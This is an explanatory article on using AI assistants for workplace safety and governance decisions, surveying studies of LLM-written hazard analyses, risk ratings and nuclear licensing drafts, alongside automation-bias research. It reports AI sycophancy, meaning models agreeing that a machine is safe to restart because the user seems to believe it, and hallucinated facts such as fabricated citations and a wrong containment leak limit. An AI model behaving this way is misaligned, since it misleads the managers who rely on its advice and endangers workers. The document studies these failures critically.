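# AI assistants as advisers on organisational governance and safety decisions

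## How AI advice enters governance and safety decisions

An AI assistant is a language model that answers questions and drafts text for a person or team. An AI agent is an assistant that can also act, for example by searching files or posting messages. Organisations now use assistants as advisers. For example, a manager asks one to list the hazards of a new process, a committee secretary asks for a briefing, or a director asks which of two strategies looks stronger. The advice may inform a safety decision, about whether an activity is safe enough to go ahead and on what conditions, or a governance decision, about who in the organisation may do what and under whose oversight.

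Every such decision has, or should have, a decision owner, meaning the named person or body with the authority to make it and the duty to answer for it. Using an assistant does not change who holds that authority and duty, but it does affect how the decision owner sees the problem. This is usually where things start to go wrong, because the assistant's list leaves something out or its recommendation ignores a fact that anyone on the shop floor could have supplied.

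### How common AI use at work is

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of US business establishments use AI, according to the latest Census Bureau figure. The Bureau asks whether a business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks. Since 19 October, an executive order has required the form to call the technology "Super Intelligence", as *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) points out. Among US employees, 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily in August 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker. Only 26% said their employer had communicated a clear plan for it.

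None of these figures measures use in governance or safety decisions. A firm or person who answered "yes" to either survey could have used AI only to tidy up an email. The nearest official data come from a Census Bureau supplement analysed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). Among firms that use AI, 45% use it for "strategy and business development", which could cover both market research and a board paper. About one business in ten answered this survey. Nobody has counted how often chatbots are used in risk assessments.

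### One decision, from near miss to restart

In an invented but ordinary case, a worker reaches into a jammed carton-sealing machine to clear it, and the sealing head moves. She pulls her hand out in time. The supervisor stops the machine and locks off its power, and the next morning the production manager has to decide whether to let it run again.

*Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, defines a near miss as an event that causes no harm but could have caused injury or ill health. It divides an investigation into four steps: gather the information, analyse it, identify measures to control the risk, then draw up an action plan and carry it out. An AI assistant can advise at almost any point in this process.

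An AI assistant can help first with finding facts. HSE divides the evidence into physical (the scene), verbal (what witnesses say) and written (risk assessments, procedures, job guides). An assistant can read years of maintenance entries and a long manual in minutes, and can put witness statements in chronological order. It can also examine some of the physical and verbal evidence through photographs and interview transcripts, but someone has to take the photographs and interview the witnesses.

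The next step is to list the hazards. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, and a hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system or activity could cause it. An assistant asked about a carton sealer might list moving parts, hot glue, electrical faults, and compressed air that can still drive the head after the power is off. HSE's *Steps needed to manage risk*, the regulator's current advice to employers, adds less generic places to look: how people actually use the plant, past accident records, and non-routine work such as maintenance and cleaning.

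Rating a risk depends heavily on local facts. The rating combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be. For severity, HSE tells investigators to consider the worst that could have happened, so a hand withdrawn in time still counts as a possible amputation. Likelihood has five grades, from "rare" to "certain", which means that the event will happen again and soon. An assistant working from a maintenance log with one near miss in six years would have reason to choose a low grade, but if operators reach into the live machine several times a shift, the right grade is near the top. HSE uses the two ratings together to set the depth of the investigation. A low result can mean a short inquiry by a line manager, while a high one brings in a team that includes employee representatives and is supervised by senior management. Underrating a risk can therefore lead to an inquiry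 that is less likely to discover the error.

The assistant may then recommend restarting the machine, restarting it with conditions, or keeping it off. Weak recommendations are easy to write, with or without software. HSE gives the example of telling operators to take care not to touch the cutters, which it calls "woolly" and treats as a sign that nobody has identified the root causes. Finally, the assistant can write the record, including ratings and an action plan. HSE wants the plan's objectives to be specific, measurable, agreed, realistic and timescaled. A language model can produce wording for each of these, but an objective is agreed only if the people concerned have agreed to it.

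### Advice, approval and accountability

Sign-off is the recorded act, such as a signature, by which a decision owner approves a document or action. Advice comes before sign-off and is not binding, so a production manager may listen to an engineer, a union safety representative and a chatbot, and overrule all three. Accountability, the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences, continues after sign-off. A firm could set up an AI agent to release a machine by itself, but software cannot be fined by a court or disciplined by an employer, so the people who gave the agent that power would have to answer for the result.

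HSE insists that an investigation team be led by, or report directly to, someone with the authority to decide and act on its recommendations. This works if that person actually makes the decision. A manager who skims a polished draft and signs it has accepted its conclusions without weighing them, but remains just as accountable.

Wrong advice can also harm people who did not ask for it. The US National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records a workshop at which Aiha Nguyen, of the research institute Data & Society, discussed a chatbot that New York City had set up to explain the law to businesses. Some of its answers were wrong and put the rights of employees and renters at risk. Nguyen pointed out that to protect themselves, employees and renters would have to know which law a business was breaking and file a complaint.

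### Why a correct list can be incomplete

The carton sealer's power is still locked off. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets out what must happen before anyone restores it. OSHA's *Release from Lockout/Tagout* begins with inspecting the work area for stray tools and checking that the machine's components are intact. The next steps, according to *Control of Hazardous Energy*, a training page from NOAA, the US oceans and weather agency, are to check that everyone is clear, notify the affected employees, and let only the people who attached the locks remove them.

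Suppose the machine passes every item on the inspection form, but the operators keep a magnet in a drawer. Holding it against the guard switch lets the machine run with the guard open. They began doing this when the purchasing department switched to cheaper card, which jams far more often, because cutting the power for each jam put them behind target. They put the magnet back in the drawer before the inspection. The form is accurate, but the machine restarts under the same conditions in which someone nearly lost a hand.

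OSHA's list is only for checking whether energy can safely be restored to a machine after servicing. The manager's mistake was using it to decide whether the cause of the near miss had gone.

Hazard lists can be assessed with two measures from information retrieval. Precision is the share of listed items that are real hazards, and recall is the share of real hazards that are listed. If a machine has twenty hazards and a list names twelve of them and nothing else, precision is 100% and recall is 60%. A reviewer can measure precision by checking each item, but measuring recall requires a complete list of hazards, which nobody in a working factory has. Experiments on generated hazard lists therefore measure recall against a reference set prepared by experts, which may itself be incomplete.

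The magnet is an example of what safety specialists treat as the gap between work as written down and work as done. The procedure tells operators to cut the power before clearing a jam, but they reach for the magnet in the drawer instead. HSE lists a picture of "how work is really done" among the main benefits of investigating, and warns that workers may find short cuts and ignore rules. The paperwork rarely comes to match the practice, partly because people have reasons not to record what they do. At the National Academies workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, observed that rewarding people for being accident-free can encourage them not to report accidents, so a log without accidents may reflect a bonus scheme rather than a safe machine.

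Facts like these make up the organisational context, which is the equipment, people, history, current procedures and commitments that bear on the decision. An assistant can use only the context that someone has typed in or stored where it can search. A better model might make more use of that context. For example, an AI agent with access to purchasing records might connect the new card with the rise in jams, which a busy manager could easily miss. But even a better model won't find the magnet if it isn't recorded in any file. Asking the operators might reveal it. IOSH's *Understanding risk assessment*, a beginner's guide from the safety profession's membership body, recommends asking workers because they "often notice hazards that management may miss". A near miss is a good time to ask, because HSE expects witnesses to be more helpful and truthful when nobody has been hurt and no prosecution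 is likely.

### How people go wrong with machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough independent checking. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a manager never asks about bypassed guards because the assistant's draft does not mention them. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice from the machine. They might replace a working switch that the assistant diagnosed as faulty, then restart the equipment.

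Some wrong advice is hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that models deliver fabrications in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else, which makes the errors hard to detect. They cite lawyers who filed a court brief containing six non-existent cases. Police advice to a safety committee in Birmingham, England, included a football match that never took place. Commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice, can also occur without hallucination, for example when advice that is true of carton sealers in general is wrong for the particular machine in use.

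Omission errors are probably the harder of the two to guard against, because a careful reader can look up a doubtful citation, but nothing in the text shows that a hazard is missing.

Careful readers are also prone to anchoring, where the first answer they see influences their later judgement. Someone who reads "likelihood: unlikely" before talking to the operators may adjust the rating slightly when they should reassess it from scratch. Investigators knew a version of this problem long before chatbots, and HSE warns that preconceived ideas about the process, the equipment or the people "may blind you to the real causes". It therefore matters whether the AI drafts the analysis for people to check (an AI-first review) or people finish their own analysis before asking the AI for gaps (a person-first review).

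The wording of a request also affects the advice, because language models tend to agree with whatever the user already seems to believe. If a manager who is behind on orders asks for confirmation that the machine is safe to restart, the model is more likely to agree. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this tendency, known as sycophancy, discourages critical evaluation. David Bates, of Harvard, told the National Academies workshop that he feared greater accuracy would also lead people to watch AI less closely.

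### What an assistant can add

There are good reasons to ask an assistant for safety advice. A language model draws on text about accidents at many plants, so it may raise a hazard, such as compressed air, that has never caused trouble at the one plant where a supervisor has worked for twenty years. It can also help people be thorough when they are tired. HSE sets seventeen questions for the fact-gathering step of an investigation alone, covering everything from maintenance and training to the weather, and an assistant can take an investigator through all of them at the end of a long shift.

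Speed is the benefit users report most readily. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) found that US employees who use AI at work report gains in speed and creativity, though these users were already more likely to hold good jobs. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. These are people's impressions of their work in general, and writing a report faster does not in itself lead to a better decision. But witnesses remember an incident best just after it happens, so saving an hour of typing is valuable if the investigator spends that hour with them.

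Many small firms have no safety professional, so they stand to gain from an assistant that can point the owner to the relevant rule and explain it in plain words. The assistant may be wrong, as New York City's chatbot was when it misstated laws that businesses must follow, but the owner can easily check the answer by reading the rule.

An assistant can also challenge a comfortable consensus. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School told the National Academies workshop that oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative keep people quiet about safety. Software has no standing to lose, so when asked for the best case against restarting, it can raise an objection that a junior technician has been holding back. Somebody has to ask for that case, though, given the pull towards agreement.

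Ibrahim and colleagues treat underreliance, or ignoring sound advice, as the opposite failure to overreliance, and trace it partly to distrust left over from a machine's past errors. A manager who rejects a whole generated list because one item is silly may also lose its sound advice about compressed air.

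## Hazard lists and risk assessments written by language models

How much a manager loses by discarding a generated hazard list depends on how good such lists usually are. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by having language models carry out established hazard analysis methods and asking specialists to mark the results. One study reported complete agreement with an expert analysis, while another found that fewer than four in ten of the generated accident scenarios were valid. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things, and most of the tests used models that are now several generations old.

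### Three methods of hazard analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst goes through a product or machine part by part and writes down how each part could fail, why, and what would follow. The analyst then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection. A high detection score means that people are unlikely to notice the fault in time. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, which helps in deciding which failures to deal with first.

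One row for the carton sealer in the near miss might look like this, with invented scores:

| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard switch | Signals "closed" while the guard is open | Worn contact | Sealing head moves while a hand is inside | 9 | 2 | 7 |

The risk priority number is 9 × 2 × 7 = 126. An assistant could write this row without knowing anything about the factory. But if operators hold a magnet against the switch several times a shift, the head can move with the guard open far more often than a worn contact would allow. An occurrence score of 9 is then more accurate than 2, and the risk priority number rises to 567.

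The number can also mislead when every score is right. A glue nozzle that drips and causes small burns would score 126 too (severity 3 × occurrence 6 × detection 7), but few people would give it the same priority as an amputation.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) suits plants in which something flows. A team works through the engineering drawing of the pipes, vessels, valves and sensors section by section, combining guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. For "more temperature" in the sealer's glue tank, the team would look for causes (a stuck thermostat), consequences (fumes or a fire) and existing safeguards. Liang and Sin (2026), of the Technical University of Denmark, describe HAZOP as highly labour-intensive because it requires so much expert discussion and manual documentation. This workload explains much of the interest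 in automating it.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines how a system is controlled, so it can find dangers even when no part has broken. The analyst maps controllers and the processes they control, as Mylius (2025) explains in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. For each control action, the analyst then considers whether it would be unsafe to provide it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. For example, the command "lower the sealing head" is unsafe whenever a hand is in the machine, even if the head works perfectly. A controller can also be a person or a department. An STPA of the carton sealer could therefore include the purchasing department, whose cheaper card caused the jams, while an FMEA of the machine's parts would have no row for that department.

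### What a good score can mean

Studies of generated analyses use words like "quality" and "accuracy" for at least three different things: validity (the list's precision), coverage (its recall) and fit (whether the ratings suit the particular site).

Suppose an assistant lists 30 hazards for a packing line. An engineer checks every item and strikes out three, so validity is 90%. But many of the remaining 27 repeat each other in different words. "Hand caught in sealing head", "crush injury at sealing station" and "contact with moving parts while sealing" are all the same hazard, and only ten hazards remain after the engineer merges such items. A team that has spent a week on the line knows of 25 hazards, including all ten, so coverage is 40%. If the assistant's ratings suit this line for only four of the ten, it has found and correctly rated 16% of the 25 hazards.

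A vendor could truthfully advertise this list as 90% accurate, but none of the three percentages shows whether the 15 missing hazards include the one most likely to kill somebody.

Measuring fit requires someone who knows the site. The early studies mostly measured validity, the easiest of the three qualities to check, or asked experts for an overall opinion.

### How many of the items are valid

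*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) describes one of the first tests, an STPA of a water heater. Diemert and Weber gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3, a plain description of the heater and a definition of a dangerous event, such as water leaving the tank at more than 90°C. They then asked it 78 questions using STPA's guide words, such as whether switching the heater on too early could cause that event. The two researchers, both experienced in STPA, coded every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

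Of ChatGPT's 78 answers about a water heater, 64% contained something useful and 59% contained something incorrect, so at least 18 contained both. The share of incorrect words rose with the heater's complexity, from 11% for the simplest version to 36% for the most complex, which had extra valves and a second feedback loop. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that the inflow valve does not affect the temperature of the water leaving the tank, although cold water flowing in cools the water already there.

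Diemert and Weber marked the answers themselves, whereas Collier, Gruss and Abrahams (2025), in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, used outside judges who had worked in product safety for at least two years. In November 2023 the researchers had ChatGPT 3.5 assess fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds, dry-erase boards and bath toys, all chosen from US recall records. For each one, ChatGPT had to list ways the product could fail, fill in an FMEA table, suggest ways to reduce the risks, and advise designers, users and regulators.

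The professionals thought ChatGPT was better at brainstorming failures and remedies than at the rest of the work. They found errors and inconsistencies, and considered its guidance too generic, sometimes outlandish and shallower than an expert's. Other language models showed similar strengths and weaknesses. The advice seemed too generic partly because the prompts named a type of product rather than a model or brand, which Collier and colleagues chose to do to get a wide range of possible failures. But a safety engineer normally assesses a particular hammer, and a fair test of the advice would supply its drawings and complaint records.

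In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same plant drawing and standard prompt for a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Each model produced a worksheet dozens of pages long, which the researchers compared with one prepared by experts. Only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid, the lowest figures of any study covered here. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even at the 37% rate, a reviewer would have to separate about 13 valid scenarios from 21 invalid ones in a worksheet of that length.

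All four models nevertheless scored above 86% for similarity to the expert worksheet. A wrong scenario can score highly because it may differ from a correct one by a single word. For a vessel that is being filled, "pressure rises because the outlet valve is closed" makes sense, but "pressure rises because the outlet valve is open" does not. A purchaser who sees a similarity score in a sales brochure should ask how many scenarios an engineer accepted.

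Lee and colleagues also found that most of the suggested safeguards were procedures, which depend on people following instructions. Safety engineers usually try to design a hazard out first, then add physical protection, and rely on warnings and training only if neither is possible. A worksheet full of procedures has the same weakness as telling operators to take care near the cutters, which HSE calls "woolly" advice.

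### Skipped steps and composite plants

A list of valid hazards can still be a poor analysis, because in methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) each step uses the results of the one before. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out, without help, both STPA and the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in everyday work can combine into an accident. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive and kept closer to the required format. But neither model followed up on its earlier outputs or used systems thinking, which is the reason for choosing STPA or FRAM over a simple checklist.

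*From Checklists to Chatbots* (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025) reports much the same problem in a newer model, alongside impressive technical knowledge. The researchers, from Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, asked Claude Opus 4.1 to imagine a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator, first as a straightforward accident and then with several other failures and fewer staff. The model then had to use a method developed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse how the operators might go wrong. Two experts in the method reviewed the result.

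The scenarios were technically coherent, with realistic alarms and procedures, and the model correctly identified the critical actions operators would have to take. But it left out the operational narrative, the timeline and the task analysis that the method requires before anyone identifies errors. It treated cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as separate tasks, although operators alternate between them and each affects the other. It also named the "dominant" failure modes without calculating any probabilities to show which ones dominated.

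Hildebrandt and Arigi gave Claude no documents about any real plant because they wanted to see what it already knew, but it still supplied exact figures. It set one emergency system to start at a pressure of 1,865 psi and another at 585 psi, and the two settings may not belong to the same plant design. Each figure could be correct for some plant, so an engineer who checked them one at a time against the literature might approve both and end up with an analysis that matches no real plant.

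Supplying the organisation's own records, the obvious remedy, did not work well in one trial from the chemical-process industry. *Evaluating the Limitations of Generative AI in the Analysis of PHA Recommendations* (2025) describes an attempt to use AI to find trends in 800 recommendations from process hazard analyses (PHAs). The AI could not consistently categorise recommendations that differed in subtle ways, and it missed patterns that took specialist knowledge to recognise. It was more helpful with straightforward engineering evaluations during the PHAs. The result may not hold today, because newer models handle long documents much better, but it is a reason to test an assistant on old records whose lessons the organisation already knows.

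### How many hazards people find with help

The best evidence that an assistant helps people find more hazards comes from a randomised trial. Uddin, Albert and Tamanna (2024), in *Harnessing the power of ChatGPT to promote Construction Hazard Prevention through Design*, asked 162 civil and construction engineering students to spot hazards in building designs. Students who used ChatGPT identified about 40% more hazards than those who didn't. Because students were assigned at random, the difference is unlikely to be due to better students choosing ChatGPT.

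The 40% is relative to what the other students found, so it doesn't measure how much everyone missed. If a design had 40 hazards and an unaided student found 10, a student with ChatGPT would find 14. Coverage would rise from 25% to 35%, which is a worthwhile gain, but 26 hazards would still be unidentified when building began.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to experienced staff. Uddin and colleagues ran the trial because designers are often unfamiliar with work on site, and students presumably know even less. An experienced site manager already knows the common hazards and needs help with unusual ones, which is a harder test for a language model.

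The water-heater experiment shows how easily a study can fail to test coverage. Diemert and Weber ended their description of the system with the sentence "There are no more dangerous events." In earlier trials without that sentence, ChatGPT had raised other possibilities, such as the water freezing in the tank. Adding the sentence made the answers easier to mark, because every question then concerned a known hazard. It also stopped ChatGPT from mentioning hazards that nobody had listed, which is what a safety team might most want from an assistant.

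A model can also lose marks because the reference list is incomplete. *Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025), a study of four industrial machines, reports that ChatGPT came up with scenarios and edge cases beyond those in the published analysis. Scoring every unlisted item as a mistake would have penalised the model for them. Someone has to decide whether each extra item is padding or a valid addition, and that takes the same expertise as writing the reference list.

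### Risk ratings on 2026 models

Ratings have had less attention than lists, although they often determine what an organisation does. The largest test on recent models comes from the car industry. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the *SAFARI* benchmark from 3,000 hazard cases that certified safety engineers had analysed in industrial projects. In every case the car produces drive force that the driver did not ask for, while the road, weather, visibility, speeds and other road users vary.

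Car makers rate hazardous events under ISO 26262, an international safety standard. Engineers grade how severe the harm would be, how often a car is in that situation (exposure), and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm (controllability). A table converts the three grades into a risk class. The lowest class is QM, for "quality management", which requires no special safety measures. Above it are A, B, C and D, with D the most demanding. Because the table is fixed, a wrong class comes from at least one wrong grade.

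Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1,000 of the cases. For each case, a model received a structured description and three solved examples, then wrote an account of the hazard and graded it. Another language model scored the accounts against the engineers' versions. A check on 180 outputs had shown that its scores closely tracked those of human experts.

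Every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 at naming who was at risk when given only the examples. The models were far worse at reproducing the engineers' chain of events from fault to harm, where the best score was 0.200. Wu and colleagues describe the models as generally good at generating hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with that score. The models' accounts were plausible, but most differed substantially from what the engineers had written.

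GPT-5.5 had the best result for the risk class, a macro-F1 of 0.261. F1 combines precision and recall for one class into a number between 0 and 1, and macro-F1 is the average across classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Equal weighting matters because QM is so common in the data. If half the cases in a four-class test were QM, a program that always answered "QM" would be right 50% of the time but miss every serious hazard. Its macro-F1 would be about 0.17, because its F1 would be 0.67 for QM and zero for the other three classes.

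When Wu and colleagues asked nine models to write out their reasoning before answering, one of them, Qwen3.5-122B, reached the highest plain accuracy in the study, at 53%. But across the nine models, the share of class A, B and C hazards wrongly graded as QM, which requires no special safety measures, rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For class C, the most serious in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. An engineer who asks an assistant to "think step by step" probably expects a more careful answer, but here the extra reasoning would have left more hazards without the safety measures they needed. It did help the models estimate how quickly a car must respond to a fault.

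The results look weaker still when compared with a few rules of thumb that Wu and colleagues wrote, such as giving the top severity grade whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved and otherwise grading by the difference in speed. Of the 18 combinations of model and prompt, the rules beat 13 on controllability, 12 on severity and 5 on the final risk class, but none on exposure. GPT-5.5 with examples alone beat the rules on all four.

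Wu and colleagues describe an error in a scenario where a car on an urban road suddenly accelerates towards a slower vehicle 33 metres ahead. The engineers described the car as travelling downhill, while the model wrote of a "straight urban road" and left out the distance. Wu and colleagues classify this as an omission of context, which is correct for the distance. But the printed scenario does not mention a slope, so the model may have had no way of knowing about the hill, whereas the engineers had been in the workshop where the team discussed that road.

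In the other case, a car is already slowing down from 40 km/h as somebody crosses the road 33 metres ahead. The engineers thought the driver could easily avoid a collision and assigned class B. The model gave most weight to how bad a collision would be, rated it very hard to avoid, and assigned class D. This error is on the safe side, but it could lead a manufacturer to spend heavily on the wrong problem. Because models err in both directions, a company cannot correct their ratings by moving every one up a class.

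The figures warrant some caution. The benchmark covers only one type of malfunction. Two reviewers agreed on about 90% of the reference answers, but they were checking existing ratings, which usually produces more agreement than rating from scratch. The benchmark also has no score for engineers working from only the same short descriptions, so some of the models' failures might be ones that any outsider would make. This should not do much to reassure a company deciding whether to use an assistant, since an assistant that has only a short description is in an outsider's position.

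### Working in stages with an engineer

Results improve when an engineer works with the model. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for an STPA of an automatic emergency brake and of a system for managing electricity demand. They judged ChatGPT too unreliable to use without human intervention, but found that it may outperform human experts if people design the collaboration carefully.

In Iyenghar's study of four machines, ChatGPT's risk analyses reached complete agreement with the published ones. The machines were a motorised gate, an autonomous transport vehicle, a weaving machine and a rotary printing press. ChatGPT drafted each analysis and revised it after feedback from an expert. The study's title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it, and the expert's feedback could have cued ChatGPT in a similar way. If the expert knew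 the right answer and the exchange continued until ChatGPT reached it, the final agreement is weak evidence of how much ChatGPT would contribute to the analysis of a machine that nobody had analysed before.

The ratings in that study also show how much risk assessment depends on observing the work. Under the machinery standard that Iyenghar used, exposure is frequent if an operator enters the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or more than 32 times in an eight-hour shift. The frequency of exposure, the severity of the harm and the chance of avoiding it together determine how reliable the safety controls must be. ChatGPT can explain the rule, but someone has to watch the machine and count the operator's visits.

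Engineers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, a German research institute, have built software that lets users check its work along the way. The institute's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes three phases. The tool first turns an engineer's short account of a system into a list of what the system should do, which the engineer corrects. It then uses the corrected list to generate possible hazards under headings taken from safety standards, and the engineer can remove duplicates and irrelevant items. The tool suggests ratings only after these steps.

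This should prevent some of the failures in the earlier experiments. An engineer who has to approve the description of the system can add the hill before the model looks for hazards, and removing duplicates would have exposed the padding in the invented list of 30. But Fraunhofer IKS reports no measurements of how many hazards the tool finds, and the tool's checkpoints would not reveal a hazard that neither the engineer nor the model had thought of.

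### Drafting nuclear safety documents

The US nuclear industry is now moving from experiments like these towards regular use. Developers must produce a long safety analysis to get a reactor authorised, and much of the work is pulling facts from hundreds of engineering documents. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) of Idaho National Laboratory tried to automate part of this work. They used a Microsoft tool running GPT-4o, with access to the project's records, to draft one chapter of the analysis for a real test facility hosting a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor.

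Nuclear safety analysts who reviewed the chapter found it wordy and short of numbers. It described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which are features of other reactor types, not this design. It also gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, although the facility was built for reactors of up to 20 megawatts. The reviewers still thought the draft was a useful starting point and estimated that it would cut the writing time by about half. The laboratory later called this reduction "demonstrated", although nobody had tested it by timing two teams on the same job.

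The most worrying error was a wrong figure in a section that the researchers generated for a closer comparison. The tool gave the limit on leakage from the containment building in a pressure test as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second. The design document sets the limit at 5,500, and no source document supported the higher figure. A reader would have no reason to doubt it, because the unit, the test pressure and the phrasing were all correct.

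Newer models did better. Sinha Roy and colleagues gave the same prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and both stated the leak limit correctly. The researchers' average scores were 2.5 out of 5 for GPT-4o, 3.3 for GPT-5.2 and 5 for Claude. But GPT-5.2 did not mention the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down automatically when something goes wrong. It still received full marks for factual correctness because every fact it included was right. The test covered only one section of a real document, but it shows that an answer can be valid and still have incomplete coverage.

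The researchers also varied how closely a passage in the project files had to match a request before the tool would use it. With a loose setting, the draft included many features that are found in many nuclear plants but that nobody had clearly traced to this one. With the strictest setting, it kept closer to the sources but lost useful details such as the wind and snow loads. Some information was unavailable at any setting, because the search software could not read tables or images, where engineers had put many of the parameters, and because the unfinished design lacked some values.

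In a second trial, a tool from the company Everstar turned an existing safety analysis into 208 pages of an NRC licence application in one day, according to the US Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026). A team would normally need four to six weeks. The tool also identified information missing from the source documents. Finding such gaps before submission can save months of correspondence with the regulator.

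The tool converted a safety analysis that experts had already written, so the trial did not test whether it could find hazards. A department spokesperson quoted in Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) said that the tool needed to get better at telling a parameter's safety limits, which a plant must not cross, from its operating range, where the plant normally runs. A draft that mixed them up could present a dangerous pressure as a normal one. The expert who reviewed the document considered it about as good as a "Revision 0", a first version that engineers expect to correct.

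Both trials used a generic reactor with no imminent plans for construction. The Energy Department plans a pilot using approved safety documents from willing companies, and Idaho National Laboratory intends to use its tool on LOTUS, a test bed for new reactors. Graham (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* that the regulator is also using AI, and that the NRC's chief data officer, Basia Sall, said in June that it was shortening the agency's reviews. If applicants and reviewers come to rely on similar models, both could overlook the same omission.

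AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that the drive to "fast-track" nuclear projects, including proposals to relax long-established methods of risk analysis, endangers nuclear safety and security. If regulators did relax those methods, fewer checks would remain to catch an error in an AI-generated licensing draft.

The department responds that experts will remain in charge. It wants AI to write the first drafts and specialists to spend their time refining and reviewing them. This relies on specialists noticing what a draft has left out, but *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) presents a formal model of how working with an AI could give them new blind spots.

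## How reviewing an AI draft differs from starting the analysis yourself

Researchers studied blind spots of this kind long before language models existed. In 1990 a NASA team tested electronic checklists on airline pilots in a flight simulator. The crews with the most automated checklist were the most likely to shut down the wrong engine, although the numbers were small.

### A fire warning in a flight simulator

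*Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) compared three kinds of checklist. With the traditional kind, a pilot read the items from a printed card. The other two appeared on a touch screen. In the manual version, a pilot had to acknowledge every item. In the automatic version, the computer, which could sense about 70% of the items, marked completed ones itself and left the rest to the crew.

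*Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994) gives the fullest account of the experiment. Twenty-four pilots from one US airline formed 12 crews, and four crews used each kind of checklist. After a day of training, each crew flew three short trips and then took off from San Francisco for Los Angeles. Just after take-off, an engine fire warning came on for nine seconds. The crew of another aircraft reported hitting birds. No other instrument showed a fire, but both engines had lost power, and the right one was producing very little thrust.

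Every crew landed safely, but some shut down the left engine on the way. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, treated this as an error because the right engine had the real problem. According to Segal, one of the four crews with the paper checklist did this, compared with two of the four with the manual checklist and three of the four with the automatic one, though one of those three restarted the engine immediately. Crews with more automated checklists also discussed fewer pieces of information. Mosier and colleagues suggest that a more automated checklist encourages pilots to rely on what it shows about the aircraft instead of looking at the aircraft's own systems.

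A manager who reads an AI draft instead of visiting the packing line could go wrong in the same way. But the experiment is weak evidence that the checklist caused the errors. Of the eight crews with paper or automatic checklists, four shut down the engine, one in one group and three in the other. If the checklist made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven almost half the time. Segal points out that Mosier did not test the result rigorously. An experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit throughout gave the automatic crews the highest overall ratings. Segal also says that a quick landing is arguably the right response to a bird strike just after take-off, and five of the six fastest crews to return had electronic checklists.

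Later evidence favours electronic checklists for routine work. Myers (2016), in *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists*, cites an unpublished simulator study in which Boeing found 46% fewer errors with electronic checklists than with paper ones. Pilots using a paper card can skip an item or lose their place when interrupted, and software prevents much of this. Myers also warns that no checklist, paper or electronic, can cover every unusual situation. The bird strike was one such situation, because the crew had to work out which engine was failing before a checklist could help.

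### When the aid stays silent

A larger experiment measured what people miss when a machine usually alerts them to events. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft, using a joystick to follow a target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for six more. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

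Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (omission errors), while students without it missed 0.18. Commission errors were even more common. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

The students made these errors even though they expected the aid to miss some events. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. A warning at the top of a draft that AI can make mistakes may therefore do little to protect the reader.

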